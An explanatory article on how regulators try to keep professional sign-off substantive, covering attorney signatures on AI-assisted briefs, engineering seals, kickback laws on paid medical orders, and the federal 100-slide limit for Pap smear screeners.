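# Volume caps, time records, audits and payment bans as safeguards against rubber-stamped professional sign-off

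## What a professional signature certifies and how it becomes a formality

Sign-off is a licensed or authorised person's formal approval, without which a decision, order or document has no effect. Lawyers sign court filings, engineers seal building plans, and physicians on an insurer's payroll sign refusals to pay for treatment. Each signature certifies that a competent person examined the matter and takes responsibility for the result. Someone who signs hundreds of items a day may approve them without examining them, which is called nominal sign-off or rubber-stamping. Since the 1970s regulators, mostly in the United States, have tried to ensure that signers review what they sign. They have limited how many items one person may handle, set minimum review times, required written reasons, rechecked samples of signed work and banned payment per signature. The same problem now arises when organisations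 have a person approve the output of an AI system.

### Why a licensed person has to sign

Legislatures and professional bodies tie the signature to a licence because a licence is evidence of competence. The ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence. A signature also exposes one named person to punishment and lets a court, a patient or a building's owner hold that person to account.

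*Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) explains that Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney to sign every pleading in their own name. By presenting the paper to the court, the attorney certifies its contents to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly supplies the signature.

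The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on what a signature on a court filing certifies in Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises (1991). Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries, called seeds, to catch rivals who copied them. The president of Business Guides signed a request for an emergency order that accused Chromatic of copying ten seeds. A law clerk at the trial court spent one hour telephoning the listed businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no false information. The Supreme Court held that, under the wording of Rule 11 then in force, a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The signer cannot delegate that responsibility, and honest belief does not excuse a failure to inquire.

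Reviewers usually sign work that somebody else prepared, and engineering boards have rules on what this requires of them. In the *Alabama Administrative Code*, the Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors allows a licensee to seal another licensee's document after reviewing it "in sufficient depth" to assume responsibility for it. The New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures* requires an engineer who reviews other people's work to write a thorough evaluation of the drawings, the calculations and the codes checked, and to keep it for six years. Whoever then seals the work may be responsible for all of it, as if they had prepared it themselves.

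The engineers' society, NSPE, is stricter than New York. Under its position statement, revised in 2019, an engineer who only looks over drawings after their preparation, with no part in the design, is not in "responsible charge" of them, and the society condemns "plan-stamping" as unethical. New York lets such a reviewer sign after checking the work and leaving proof of the check. This disagreement is directly relevant to anyone who approves a machine's finished draft. Most safeguards that regulators have tried since the 1970s follow New York's view and aim for substantive review, in which the signer examines the case and could reach a different answer.

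None of these rules, with terms like "reasonable" and "sufficient depth", specifies how many minutes a file needs or how many files one person may sign in a day. The *California Code of Regulations* bans physical rubber stamps of an engineer's signature and also bans blank forms with a preprinted seal or signature, but an engineer can comply without reading the documents they sign.

### How review becomes nominal

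Work is usually finished by the time it reaches the signer. In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas dealt with a patent-case brief that five lawyers had signed. One of them had taken citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that the judge accepted that the other four knew nothing about the use of ChatGPT, but held that every signer still had a "nondelegable duty" to look into the legal authorities before signing. She only admonished the most junior of the five. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports that his supervisors had neither expected him to check the draft nor told him to. His signature was a formality from the start, and everyone on the team seems to have understood that.

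The duty alone may not deter such signatures. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a special rule for AI-assisted filings but decided that existing rules were sufficient. Yet the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reported more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. That figure covers only the errors that somebody noticed, and nobody can calculate a rate from it without the total number of filings.

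Reviewers also become less careful after a run of sound work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, draws on earlier research in which reviewers checked less when errors were rare and missed a disproportionate share of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, uses "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce work faster than people can scrutinise it. Repeated approval requests then tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before any particular failure slips through. Both works rely on the psychology of automation and add no measurements of their own.

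Pay can push in the same direction. Per-signature payment rises with the number of items a person signs or approves, so every extra minute of reading costs the signer money. In related work on medical billing, *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked* (Fang and Gong, 2017) estimated how many hours American doctors must have worked to perform everything they charged to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Their 2016 working paper reported that doctors with implausibly long hours tended to choose more expensive billing codes, and did so more often where the extra revenue was larger. They called this evidence suggestive, and it concerns billing rather than sign-off.

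Sign-off can also become a formality when one answer, yes or no, takes the signer less work than the other. At the US Board of Immigration Appeals, a 1999 procedure let a single member uphold a deportation ruling with one fixed sentence, and the regulation forbade any further explanation. A member who thought a case unsuitable for the procedure had to send it to a panel of three, according to a 2003 judgment by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 2002 the government proposed to widen the procedure. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) reported that one-sentence affirmances then rose from 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of the board's decisions, while the share of appeals decided in the immigrant's favour fell from one in four to one in ten. AILA was a critic of the change. The same proposal would also have cut the board from 23 members to 11, so the figures cannot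 separate the effect of the easier answer from that of members' fear for their jobs.

Refusal can also be the easier answer. ProPublica reported that company doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that its doctors reject claims without examining them. A safeguard has to apply to whichever answer is easier in its setting. Requiring written reasons only for refusals, for instance, makes approval even more attractive to a reviewer already inclined to approve without checking.

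### Capacity and implied review time

Volume sets a hard ceiling on all of this. Let *V* be the number of items due for review in a period, *L* the reviewer time that one item needs at the proper depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. Naito writes the capacity condition as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

For every item to be reviewed properly, the number of items multiplied by the minutes each one needs cannot exceed the minutes reviewers have. A reviewer with an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, can review 48 files that need ten minutes each. If her employer gives her 400, she has time to review only 12 per cent of them. She can read 48 properly and sign the other 352 unread, or glance at all 400, and the signatures will look the same.

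An outsider rarely knows how many minutes a file needs, but often knows how many files somebody signed. Dividing the working time by that number gives the implied review time, the most time each file can have received on average. For 400 files in eight hours, it is 72 seconds. This average can hide large differences between files. If the reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 40 hard files, about 13 seconds would remain for each of the other 360.

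An organisation that breaks the capacity condition may see no sign of it. Suppose one file in a hundred is faulty, and a reviewer handling 400 files a day catches half of the faulty ones. She finds two and misses two. If the volume doubles to 800 and the rush means she catches only a quarter, she finds two and misses six. Her manager sees two corrected errors a day in both cases. Naito makes the general point that institutions learn only from the errors they detect, so the number of detected errors can stay the same while the harm grows.

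Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The paper's best evidence that it describes real institutions comes from patent offices. When a promotion reduced the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were on average less valid. Granting is plausibly easier than refusing, since a refusal requires a reasoned rejection.

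Employers can raise *C* by hiring more reviewers, but Naito shows mathematically that this is a poor remedy when the load keeps growing. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays the day load exceeds capacity by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Limiting the number of items admitted to review stops the growth in *V* itself. Naito's result depends on an open population of submitters who can easily produce more, as with patent applications or court filings. A hospital whose own caseload sets the volume may well keep up by hiring.

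Implied review time appeals to courts and auditors because they can compute it from existing records, but it is easy to misread. In 2003 the First Circuit ruled on the case of an asylum seeker named Albathani. Records credited the board member who had rejected his appeal with more than 50 decisions on October 31, 2002, about one every ten minutes over nine hours. The judges said that nobody could review even the hearing record in ten minutes, and that they themselves had needed considerably longer than a day. They still declined to infer "from these numbers alone" that there had been no proper review, but added that evidence of systematic violations would have made it a different case. The count came from the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*. The Justice Department had objected to the count because decisions carried the date the board mailed them, which was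 not necessarily the date a member decided them. Board members privately did not dispute that some of them decided as many as 50 cases a day.

Research on Medicare billing had the same problem on a larger scale. Fang and Gong flagged about 2,300 physicians, some 3 per cent of those with at least 20 hours of Medicare work a week, whose bills implied more than 100 hours a week. In a comment on their paper, *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, Matsumoto checked the individual claims. Some doctors who had provided only 90 days of aftercare following a cataract operation appeared in the data as having performed 90 operations. The method also credited each doctor who shared a procedure with the whole of it, and some time estimates were too long. Correcting the counts and times cut the number of flagged physicians by more than half. Implied review time is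 a good reason to examine someone's files, but a poor basis for a verdict on its own.

### Five points at which a regulator can act

A volume cap limits how many patients, files or items one person may handle or approve in a period. It has an effect only if it is binding, meaning low enough to change what people do. A cap of 500 files a day would not affect the reviewer with 400, while a cap of 48 would transform the job.

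Minimum review times directly regulate how long a reviewer spends on each item. Enforcing them requires a review-time log, which records that time. The log can overstate review time because a document may be open while nobody is reading it.

Written reasons are the signer's own account of why they approved or refused a case, kept for inspection. New York's engineering evaluation, which is kept for six years, is an example. Reasons are informative when the signer could only have written them after reading that particular file. A paragraph pasted into every decision is no more informative than the signature.

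Audits check the result. In a random audit, an independent person rechecks items drawn by chance from everything a signer approved, so the findings can be generalised to all of that signer's work. A targeted audit examines people or items that show a warning sign, such as unusual volume. It finds more wrongdoing per hour of effort but gives no fair estimate of how common wrongdoing is. An auditor can also use the method of the directory publisher in the 1991 case and plant a seeded error, a known mistake among real items, to see whether the reviewer catches it. Random audits and seeded errors both give a miss rate, the share of faulty items that a reviewer passes as sound. Where a machine makes the recommendation, organisations often report the override rate instead, the share of recommendations that the human reviewer changes. This rate is much harder to interpret, because a low figure can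 mean either that the machine is very accurate or that the reviewer isn't checking.

A ban on per-signature payment removes a motive for haste but does not give reviewers more time. A salaried reviewer with a quota of 400 files in an eight-hour day still has an average of 72 seconds for each.

### What "it worked" can mean

Three questions apply to each safeguard below: whether people complied, whether decisions improved, and whether the improvement was worth the lost access or added cost. Regulators can most often answer the first, because signatures are easy to count.

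Suppose the employer in the example accepts a cap of 48 files a day. The log can easily show compliance, but it reveals little about the quality of the decisions, because a reviewer could still spend only one minute on each file. Only a lower miss rate would show that the extra time went into reading. Even if the miss rate falls to almost nothing, the employer needs eight more reviewers to handle the other 352 files, or the people behind those files wait. Some of them may have been better off with a hurried signature today than a careful one next month.

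## Laws against paying for signatures, from 1972 to today

A ban on per-signature payment is probably the simplest of these safeguards to write into law, and American medicine has had one for more than fifty years. President Richard Nixon signed the first version of the federal Anti-Kickback Statute on 30 October 1972, according to *50 Years In, Industry Has Knives Out for Potent Kickback Law* (2023). The law protects public health programmes, including Medicare and Medicaid (which serves people on low incomes), from companies that pay for medical business. These programmes often cover a laboratory test or a knee brace only after a doctor or nurse practitioner has signed an order, so a company that wants the business has a reason to buy the signature.

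The 1972 version named only "bribes", "kickbacks" and "rebates". According to an American Bar Association article on the statute's terms, two federal appeals courts soon disagreed about what a "kickback" was. In 1977 Congress added the word "remuneration" to cover the transfer of anything of value in any form. Fraud had kept rising, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *20 things to know about the Anti-Kickback Statute*, and Congress also raised the offence from a misdemeanour to a felony. The same amendments exempted payments to employees, which is now the law's largest loophole for anyone who wants signatures quickly.

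### What the Anti-Kickback Statute forbids

The Social Security Administration's *Criminal Penalties for Acts Involving Federal Health Care Programs* contains the current text. Prosecutors must show that someone offered, paid, asked for or received something of value, in cash or in kind, in order to obtain or reward a referral, or the purchase, order or recommendation of an item or service. The item or service must be one that a federal health care programme might pay for, at least in part. The accused must also have acted "knowingly and willfully", but need not have known that this law existed.

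Suppose a laboratory gives a doctor $50 each time she signs a request for a genetic test on a Medicare patient. If both act knowingly and willfully, the laboratory commits a felony by paying and the doctor commits one by accepting. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the test was unnecessary or that the doctor failed to read the patient's file. This makes the ban much easier to enforce than a duty to review, because bank records can show a payment, while it is hard to prove what a doctor was thinking when she signed. The ban does not cover a doctor who signs carelessly but receives no money for it.

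Each violation carries a fine of up to $100,000 and up to ten years in prison. Congress set those maximums in February 2018, when it quadrupled the fine and doubled the prison term. A bill to Medicare that results from a kickback also counts as a false claim under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A company can therefore owe money on every order it bought.

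The Anti-Kickback Statute applies only to health programmes that the federal government funds at least in part, and to certain state health programmes. It excludes federal employees' health insurance. It doesn't apply if a private insurer pays for the knee brace, or to the engineers and lawyers whose signatures the previous section described. State laws fill part of the gap by banning fee-splitting, in which a professional shares a fee with whoever supplied the patient, and by limiting companies that practise medicine. These rules vary by state.

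The statute covers payment for ordering or recommending something, so by its wording it does not reach an insurer that pays a doctor for each refusal. Congress also exempted some managed-care contracts that put a doctor or clinic at "substantial financial risk" for the cost or amount of care their patients use, which means a doctor can earn more under these contracts when patients receive less care.

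The closest thing to a rule against paying for refusals is in the Stark Law, a companion federal law on doctors who send patients to businesses with which they have a financial relationship. According to Bricker's *Comparison Chart of Anti-Kickback Safe Harbors and Stark Exceptions* (2021), a physician incentive plan may take account of how much business a doctor generates, but it may not include a specific payment to reduce or limit medically necessary care for a specific patient. A bonus for low spending across a thousand patients seems compatible with that wording, though it gives the doctor a mild financial reason to refuse care to each of them. Companies that insurers pay from the savings on refused treatment have a similar incentive.

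### Pay that the law allows

The exemption for employees covers "any amount paid by an employer to an employee" for work in providing covered items or services, as long as the employment is genuine. It does not require the pay to match the market rate or to stay the same regardless of how many orders the employee signs.

The rules for contractors are stricter. Contractors can rely on a safe harbour, a set of conditions in the regulations under which a payment is exempt from the statute. The safe harbour for personal services requires a signed written agreement that lasts at least a year and covers all the services the contractor provides. The services must not exceed what the business reasonably needs. The two sides must agree in advance how the pay will be calculated, and the pay must be consistent with fair market value, roughly what two unconnected parties would agree on. Above all, the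 calculation must not take into account the "volume or value" of any referrals that Medicare or a state programme might pay for. A doctor who advises a laboratory meets that condition if she receives $200 an hour however many patients she refers to it.

A payment that misses one of these conditions loses its exemption, but it is not automatically a crime. Prosecutors must still prove every element of the offence, including the purpose of the payment. Much ordinary business between doctors and companies is neither exempt nor necessarily criminal.

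The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which writes the safe harbours, relaxed the one for personal services on 19 January 2021. Jones Day's *Recent Changes to the Anti-Kickback Statute's Personal Services Safe Harbor* (2021) describes the requirements that OIG removed. The parties used to have to fix the total pay for the whole contract in advance, which is hard for someone who works irregular hours. A part-time contract also had to state the schedule, the length of each period of work and the exact charge for it. The parties now have to fix only the method for calculating pay in advance.

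The old rule on part-time work had the side effect of helping investigators estimate review times, because it required contracts to specify hours. If a contract specified three hours every Tuesday and the doctor signed 200 orders each Tuesday, an investigator could calculate an implied review time of 54 seconds per order. This was only an estimate, since the doctor could have worked longer or shorter than the contract specified. The Inspector General dropped the requirement to let clinics use part-time staff as needed, which is a real benefit to a small clinic with unpredictable demand.

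The 2021 rules also allowed payment for results. A company may reward a contractor for improving patients' health, or for cutting an insurer's costs without harming the quality of care. Clinical evidence must support the measure of success, and the parties must check performance at least once a year. Laboratories, drug makers and most sellers of medical equipment cannot use this option, which excludes many of the businesses with the strongest interest in buying signatures. In principle the approach could suit sign-off well, since an employer could reward a reviewer for a low miss rate on rechecked files, but the 2021 rules were not designed for that purpose.

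Congress set stricter rules for laboratories, recovery homes for people with addictions and clinical treatment facilities. Section 220 of the federal criminal code, reproduced by FindLaw, punishes kickbacks for sending them business with up to ten years in prison and a $200,000 fine for each occurrence. Like the Anti-Kickback Statute, it exempts payments to employees, but only if their pay does not vary with the business they generate. A laboratory that pays its sales staff per patient could therefore qualify for the Anti-Kickback Statute's employee exemption and still violate section 220. Section 220 does not stop employers from setting quotas.

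### How telemedicine companies bought signatures

HHS OIG's *Special Fraud Alert*, issued on 20 July 2022 after dozens of investigations, is the clearest official account of a market in signatures. It concerns companies that claimed to offer medical care by telephone or video. The schemes varied but usually followed a similar course.

A call centre, a sales agent or an online advertisement first found people who might accept a free or cheap brace, skin cream or genetic test. A company then recruited doctors and nurse practitioners to sign the orders. It often told them that they did not need to contact the patient, or that a phone call was enough, and it gave them no chance to see the patient's real medical records. Sometimes it chose the product in advance. In many cases the company then sold the signed order to another business, which billed Medicare.

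The companies commonly paid signers a fee that rose with the number of items ordered. Some instead described it as payment "per review, audit, consult, or assessment of medical charts", so that a signer could believe, or claim to believe, that the money was for reading the charts.

The Inspector General published seven warning signs, some of which describe nominal sign-off more than bribery. One is that the signer has too little contact with the patient, or too little information, to judge whether the item is necessary. The alert mentions "medical records" that held only basic personal details or a medical history that looked like a template. Another is that the company offers a single product or type of product, which may leave the signer nothing else to prescribe. A third is that nobody expects the signer to follow up, for example by discussing the result of a genetic test with the patient.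 Even a conscientious doctor with unlimited time could not have done a substantive review under these conditions, because the company had withheld what she needed to reach a different answer.

The remaining signs concern the business. They include recruitment of patients by salespeople and pay that depends on the volume of orders, whatever it is called. A company is also suspect if it serves only patients in federal programmes and takes no other insurance, or if it claims to serve no such patients but may be billing federal programmes anyway. The last sign covers an obvious way around the statute, since a signer who believes no federal money is involved might think the payment lawful.

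The Inspector General took care not to condemn remote medicine itself, acknowledging that many practitioners had used telehealth properly to provide necessary care during the COVID-19 emergency. No single warning sign determines whether an arrangement is illegal, and the alert created no new duties. A doctor may lawfully review charts remotely for a fee, but the office warned that the fee will look like a payment for orders if she knows nothing about the patients and her pay rises with the number of orders.

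On the same day, the Justice Department announced charges against 36 defendants in 13 federal districts, according to Jones Walker's *OIG Special Fraud Alert*. ArentFox Schiff's *OIG Warns Health Care Practitioners About Fraud Schemes With Telemedicine Companies* puts the alleged fraud at $1.2 billion. Individual signers had already been prosecuted. The alert cites a Georgia nurse practitioner convicted in 2022 and two in Montana who admitted a scheme to defraud Medicare of more than $18 million. Federal prosecutors in western Michigan announced similar cases in 2021 under the name "Happy Clickers".

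### Four ways to pay the same physician

A hypothetical example shows which kinds of pay the law applies to. A telemedicine company sells knee braces to Medicare patients and needs a physician to approve each one. Reviewing a chart properly takes ten minutes, and glancing at it and signing takes one. Half the charts justify a brace. The company can pay the physician in four ways, each at a rate that earns a careful reviewer $150 an hour.

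If the company pays a fee *p* for each order approved, her hourly earnings are

60 × *p* × *a* / *t*

where *a* is the share of charts she approves and *t* is the number of minutes she spends on each. With a fee of $50, a careful hour brings in 60 × 50 × 0.5 / 10, or $150. If she approves everything after one minute, it brings in $3,000. That is twenty times as much. Haste accounts for a factor of ten, and saying yes to every chart doubles the result again.

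If the company pays $25 for each chart regardless of the answer, *a* drops out of the formula and she earns 60 × 25 / *t* an hour. Her pay no longer favours approval, but she still earns $1,500 in a hurried hour, ten times as much as in a careful one. An hourly rate or a salary removes *t* as well.

| How the company pays | Careful hour | Hurried hour | Position under the Anti-Kickback Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
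| $50 for each order approved | $150 | $3,000 | Forbidden |
| $25 for each chart, whatever the answer | $150 | $1,500 | Depends on whether the fee is really for orders |
| $150 an hour, as a contractor | $150 | $150 | Exempt if the contract meets the safe harbour |
| $1,200 for an eight-hour day, as an employee with a quota of 400 charts | $150 | $150 | Exempt if the employment is genuine |

Paying a physician per order clearly falls under the ban, because the company gives money in return for ordering something that Medicare will pay for. This is true even if the company calls the physician a consultant.

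Payment per chart is harder to judge. If a reviewer refuses half the charts, she earns as much for refusing a brace as for approving one, and there is a fair argument that her fee doesn't depend on orders. If she approves 59 charts out of 60, her fees rise almost exactly in step with the orders, and the arrangement works much like a payment of about $25 per order. The company's treatment of strict reviewers would then be good evidence of its purpose. A company that keeps sending charts to someone who refuses most of them is probably paying for judgment, and one that drops her after a week probably isn't. If the fee is honest, reading each chart in a minute doesn't violate this statute.

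A physician paid by the hour may still have an indirect reason to hurry. Her agreement must last a year to qualify for the safe harbour, but since 2021 it no longer has to guarantee her a schedule, so the company could offer more hours to physicians who approve more braces. Giving hours in return for orders would be a kickback, since the ban covers indirect payment. To prove it, an investigator would have to compare the hours and approval rates of many physicians, because no single payment would look wrong.

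The statute does least to prevent rubber-stamping by salaried physicians, who earn the same whether they approve or refuse. A physician told to review 400 charts a day cannot review them properly, and she may lose her job if she tries. The quota is not remuneration, and the statute exempts her salary. Even a bonus for each approved brace seems to fall within the words of the employee exemption, although other laws still apply, including those against billing Medicare for items that patients do not need. A company that fears the ban on buying signatures can therefore hire the signers, which also gives it more control over their speed.

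### The Sorensen decision and payment further up the chain

Companies can also pay people who bring paperwork to the signer, and in 2025 a federal appeals court decided that some such payments are legal. The case concerned Mark Sorensen, who owned a company that distributed orthopaedic braces. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Clarifies the Bounds of Anti-Kickback Statute Elements* (2025) explains that he worked with a manufacturer and two marketing firms that advertised the braces. Interested patients sent in their personal details and their doctor's name, and the doctor then received an order form to sign. Prosecutors alleged $87 million in fraudulent Medicare bills, of which the government paid $23.6 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Seventh Circuit Considers When Legal Marketing Transforms Into Illegal Kickbacks*. Sorensen was convicted at trial of conspiracy and paying kickbacks.

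On 14 April 2025 the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, overturned Sorensen's conviction for lack of evidence. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Sorensen* (2025), Sorensen had paid advertisers and a manufacturer, not physicians. The advertisers had no influence over the medical decision, and the judges held that advertising is not a "referral" under the statute.

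The doctors had been free to sign the forms or ignore them. Epstein Becker Green's *New Seventh Circuit Decision Signals Greater Flexibility for Healthcare Marketing Services* reports that they declined 80 per cent of the orders from one of the marketers, a figure that would have been very unusual at a company that sold signed orders. Pay may explain some of the difference, since Sorensen's payments did not go to the doctors, but the doctors also knew their patients, and ignoring an unwanted form takes no work. Some of the declined orders may have been thrown away unread, and some of the signed ones may have had no more attention. A fee per order gives a signer who would otherwise ignore the form a reason to approve it.

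Defence lawyers have welcomed the ruling, but it does not legalise paying the signer. Morgan Lewis' *Seventh Circuit Overturns AKS Conviction in DME Marketing Case* (2025) contrasts the facts with schemes in which "consulting physicians" signed brace orders for strangers. The ruling affects review indirectly, because marketers can earn money from the flow of forms, at least in those three states, and more forms mean a larger *V* in the capacity condition for the doctors who receive them.

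### Whether the bans have improved review

Enforcers have used the statute in the telemedicine prosecutions and in a case that the drug maker Biogen settled for $900 million in September 2022. *50 Years In, Industry Has Knives Out for Potent Kickback Law* quotes lawyers on both sides who regard the law as powerful. But these cases include only the people investigators caught, so they do not show how many signatures companies bought undetected or whether the remaining signers read more carefully.

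There is good reason to think the payments themselves do harm. The Inspector General concluded that volume-based fees were intended to make practitioners order unnecessary items and did so. That conclusion rests on cases that investigators selected because something had gone badly wrong. In those cases the companies also withheld records and chose the product, so nobody can separate the effect of the fee from the effect of having no records to read. Fang and Gong's work on Medicare bills points in the same direction, but it concerns billing rather than sign-off.

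Companies have kept finding new ways to pay for orders over nearly thirty years, despite a criminal law that Congress made harsher in 2018. The 2022 alert refers back to alerts from 1994 on laboratories, January 1999 on doctors who certify the need for medical equipment and home care, and 2014 on laboratories' payments to doctors. HHS OIG's *Special Fraud Alerts, Bulletins, and Other Guidance* lists more, including two notices on telemarketing by equipment suppliers, in 2003 and 2010. The problem might have been far worse without the statute, but the repeated alerts are evidence that a payment ban is not enough to prevent dishonest sign-off.

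A direct test would not be hard to design. A company that reviews charts could switch half its physicians, randomly chosen, from a fee per chart to an hourly rate and ask independent doctors to recheck a random sample from both groups. If the hourly group passed fewer faulty charts, the change in pay would be the reason. If both groups passed the same number, the haste would have another cause, such as workload or boredom. An experiment with environmental auditors in India, discussed in a later section, came closer to this test than any prosecution can, although it changed more than the auditors' pay.

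The bans mostly burden lawful arrangements. The Inspector General relaxed the safe harbour in 2021 because its conditions hindered flexible part-time work and contracts that reward good results. A doctor or clinic outside the safe harbour has to accept some legal risk or pay for advice. However, a payment ban does not limit how many patients anyone may see, so it need not create a queue as a binding volume cap can. It is also relatively cheap to enforce where money changes hands openly.

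These advantages are greatest when the signer is an outside contractor and somebody else profits from the approval, and smallest when the signer is an employee with a quota. Laboratories that paid Pap smear readers by the slide gave them a reason to hurry. A payment ban could have addressed that incentive, but the federal rule that followed limited the number of slides instead.

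## The 100-slide limit for Pap smear readers, 1987 to 2002

For a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory technician called a cytotechnologist, or screener, examines them on a glass slide under a microscope for cancer and precancerous changes. If the screener finds something abnormal, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue) has to confirm it. If the screener finds nothing, that result is usually final. "Negative" is therefore the easier answer, and it is nearly always right. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives an example in which 25 of 1,000 slides contain abnormal cells. A screener who called all 1,000 negative without looking would be right 97.5 per cent of the time.

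### The "Pap mills" and the 1988 law

On 2 November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published an article by Walt Bogdanich about laboratories that missed cervical cancers. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) gives its headline as "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush." *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) reports that screeners at some of these laboratories read about 200 or more slides a day. A screener reading 200 slides in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

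According to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, some laboratories sold Pap smears for as little as $1 because doctors who sent them smears also ordered more expensive tests. Central Pathology in California processed about 2,600 smears a day. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the company required full-time screeners to read 100 slides a day and paid an extra $1 a slide, which led some to read more. The government moved to cut off the company's payments from Medicare and Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*, a company spokesman put those payments at about 10 per cent of its business, so a laboratory could lose them and stay open.

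Congress had already passed a broader law, the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1988), which required a federal certificate for almost any laboratory that tests human specimens, whoever pays for the test. It ordered the health secretary to set the maximum number of cytology (cell study) slides that one person may screen in 24 hours. Laboratories had to record how many slides each person screened and how many hours this took.

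The professional societies of pathologists and cytologists opposed the law, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). They wanted the government to make unaccredited laboratories join the societies' own inspection programmes. When the health department asked for comments on its rules, most pathologists wanted the doctor in charge of each laboratory to set the limits. Cytotechnologists replied that laboratories already had that freedom, and that people were reading too many slides as a result. In the Federal Register (1990), the department set a national maximum of 120 slides in 24 hours. No more than 80 could be slides that nobody had examined before, and a screener had to spread the maximum over at least six hours.

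In February 1992 the department replaced the 1990 rule with a limit of 100 slides in 24 hours. According to the Federal Register (2000), the limit was meant to ensure that each person "has sufficient time to adequately examine each slide". For a screener who read only new slides, the change raised the limit by 20 slides.

### How the limit works

The current wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*, dates from 2003 and keeps the 1992 limit. The 100 slides are one person's total across all workplaces, so a screener who reads 60 at a hospital may read only 40 more at a private laboratory that evening.

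She must also take at least eight hours over the 100. If she spends less time at the microscope, the maximum falls in proportion. With *h* as the number of hours she spends examining slides, up to eight, the most she may read is

100 × *h* / 8

Someone who screens for four hours may therefore read at most 50 slides. The limit of 100 slides in eight hours works out to at least 4.8 minutes a slide, however short the shift. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that a laboratory handling only one slide all year would break the rule if somebody screened it in four minutes.

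The rule sets a legal minimum of 4.8 minutes for the average time spent reviewing each slide and requires laboratories to keep the records needed to calculate that average. A reader can still spend less time on individual slides.

The pathologist in charge, whom the regulation calls the technical supervisor, must also set a personal limit for each screener and reconsider it at least every six months. He bases it on a recheck of her negative slides and a comparison of her readings of abnormal slides with his own. A screener who makes too many mistakes at 100 slides a day might get a limit of 80, which the laboratory must then enforce as if it were the federal maximum. The regulation also forbids laboratories to use 100 as a performance target, which is what Central Pathology had done.

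For the recheck, an experienced colleague re-examines at least 10 per cent of the cases that screeners called negative, before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory must choose cases at random and include some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. A sample of this size will miss most individual errors, but it helps the supervisor set each screener's personal limit. When a woman turns out to have a serious lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine all her negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them.

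The penalty for exceeding the limit is severe in proportion to the offence. According to Bredt, somebody must rescreen every slide that the person read that day, and the laboratory must prove this before it can pass inspection. If a screener reads 101 slides in eight hours, one over the limit, a colleague needs just over eight hours to rescreen them at 4.8 minutes each.

### Limits on paper and in the laboratory

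Bredt estimated that laboratories had set between 95 and 99 per cent of screeners at the maximum of 100 slides. It seems more likely that many supervisors entered the highest lawful number without much thought than that nearly all of these screeners could read 100 slides accurately. If so, a safeguard against nominal sign-off had itself become a formality. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, considered the assessment of each screener more important than the national limit.

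Most screeners could not lawfully reach 100. Moriarty said that someone working a full day might spend only 6.5 or seven hours at the microscope because of other duties, and the formula then allows 81 or 87 slides. Many laboratories' forms made it easy to check that nobody had passed 100, but comparing the slides with the hours took a calculator, which Bredt brought to inspections. He told Paxton that he had "never, ever seen a lab that has caught someone screening too many slides", and that the breaches he found came as a complete surprise. Some of these laboratories were pushing their staff hard, while others had few slides and poor records. This is only one inspector's experience, but it is a good reason to doubt that keeping records is enough to enforce a cap if nobody adds them up.

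Federal inspectors, or approved accreditation and state programmes, inspected laboratories at least every two years. The government also paid outside screeners to re-examine at least 100 specimens from each of a number of selected laboratories. They looked for dangerous disagreements, such as a precancerous lesion that the laboratory had reported as normal. CDC reports that 108 of the 263 laboratories (41 per cent) surveyed this way between fiscal years 1989 and 1996 had serious deficiencies. The share was 44 per cent in the first two years and 38 per cent in the last two.

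That fall is weak evidence of improvement, because the government chose some laboratories at random and others because of complaints, so the mix of laboratories surveyed may have changed. The deficiencies also covered much more than workload. The surveys led the government to close ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health between 1992 and 1994, fewer than 1 per cent of those with certificates.

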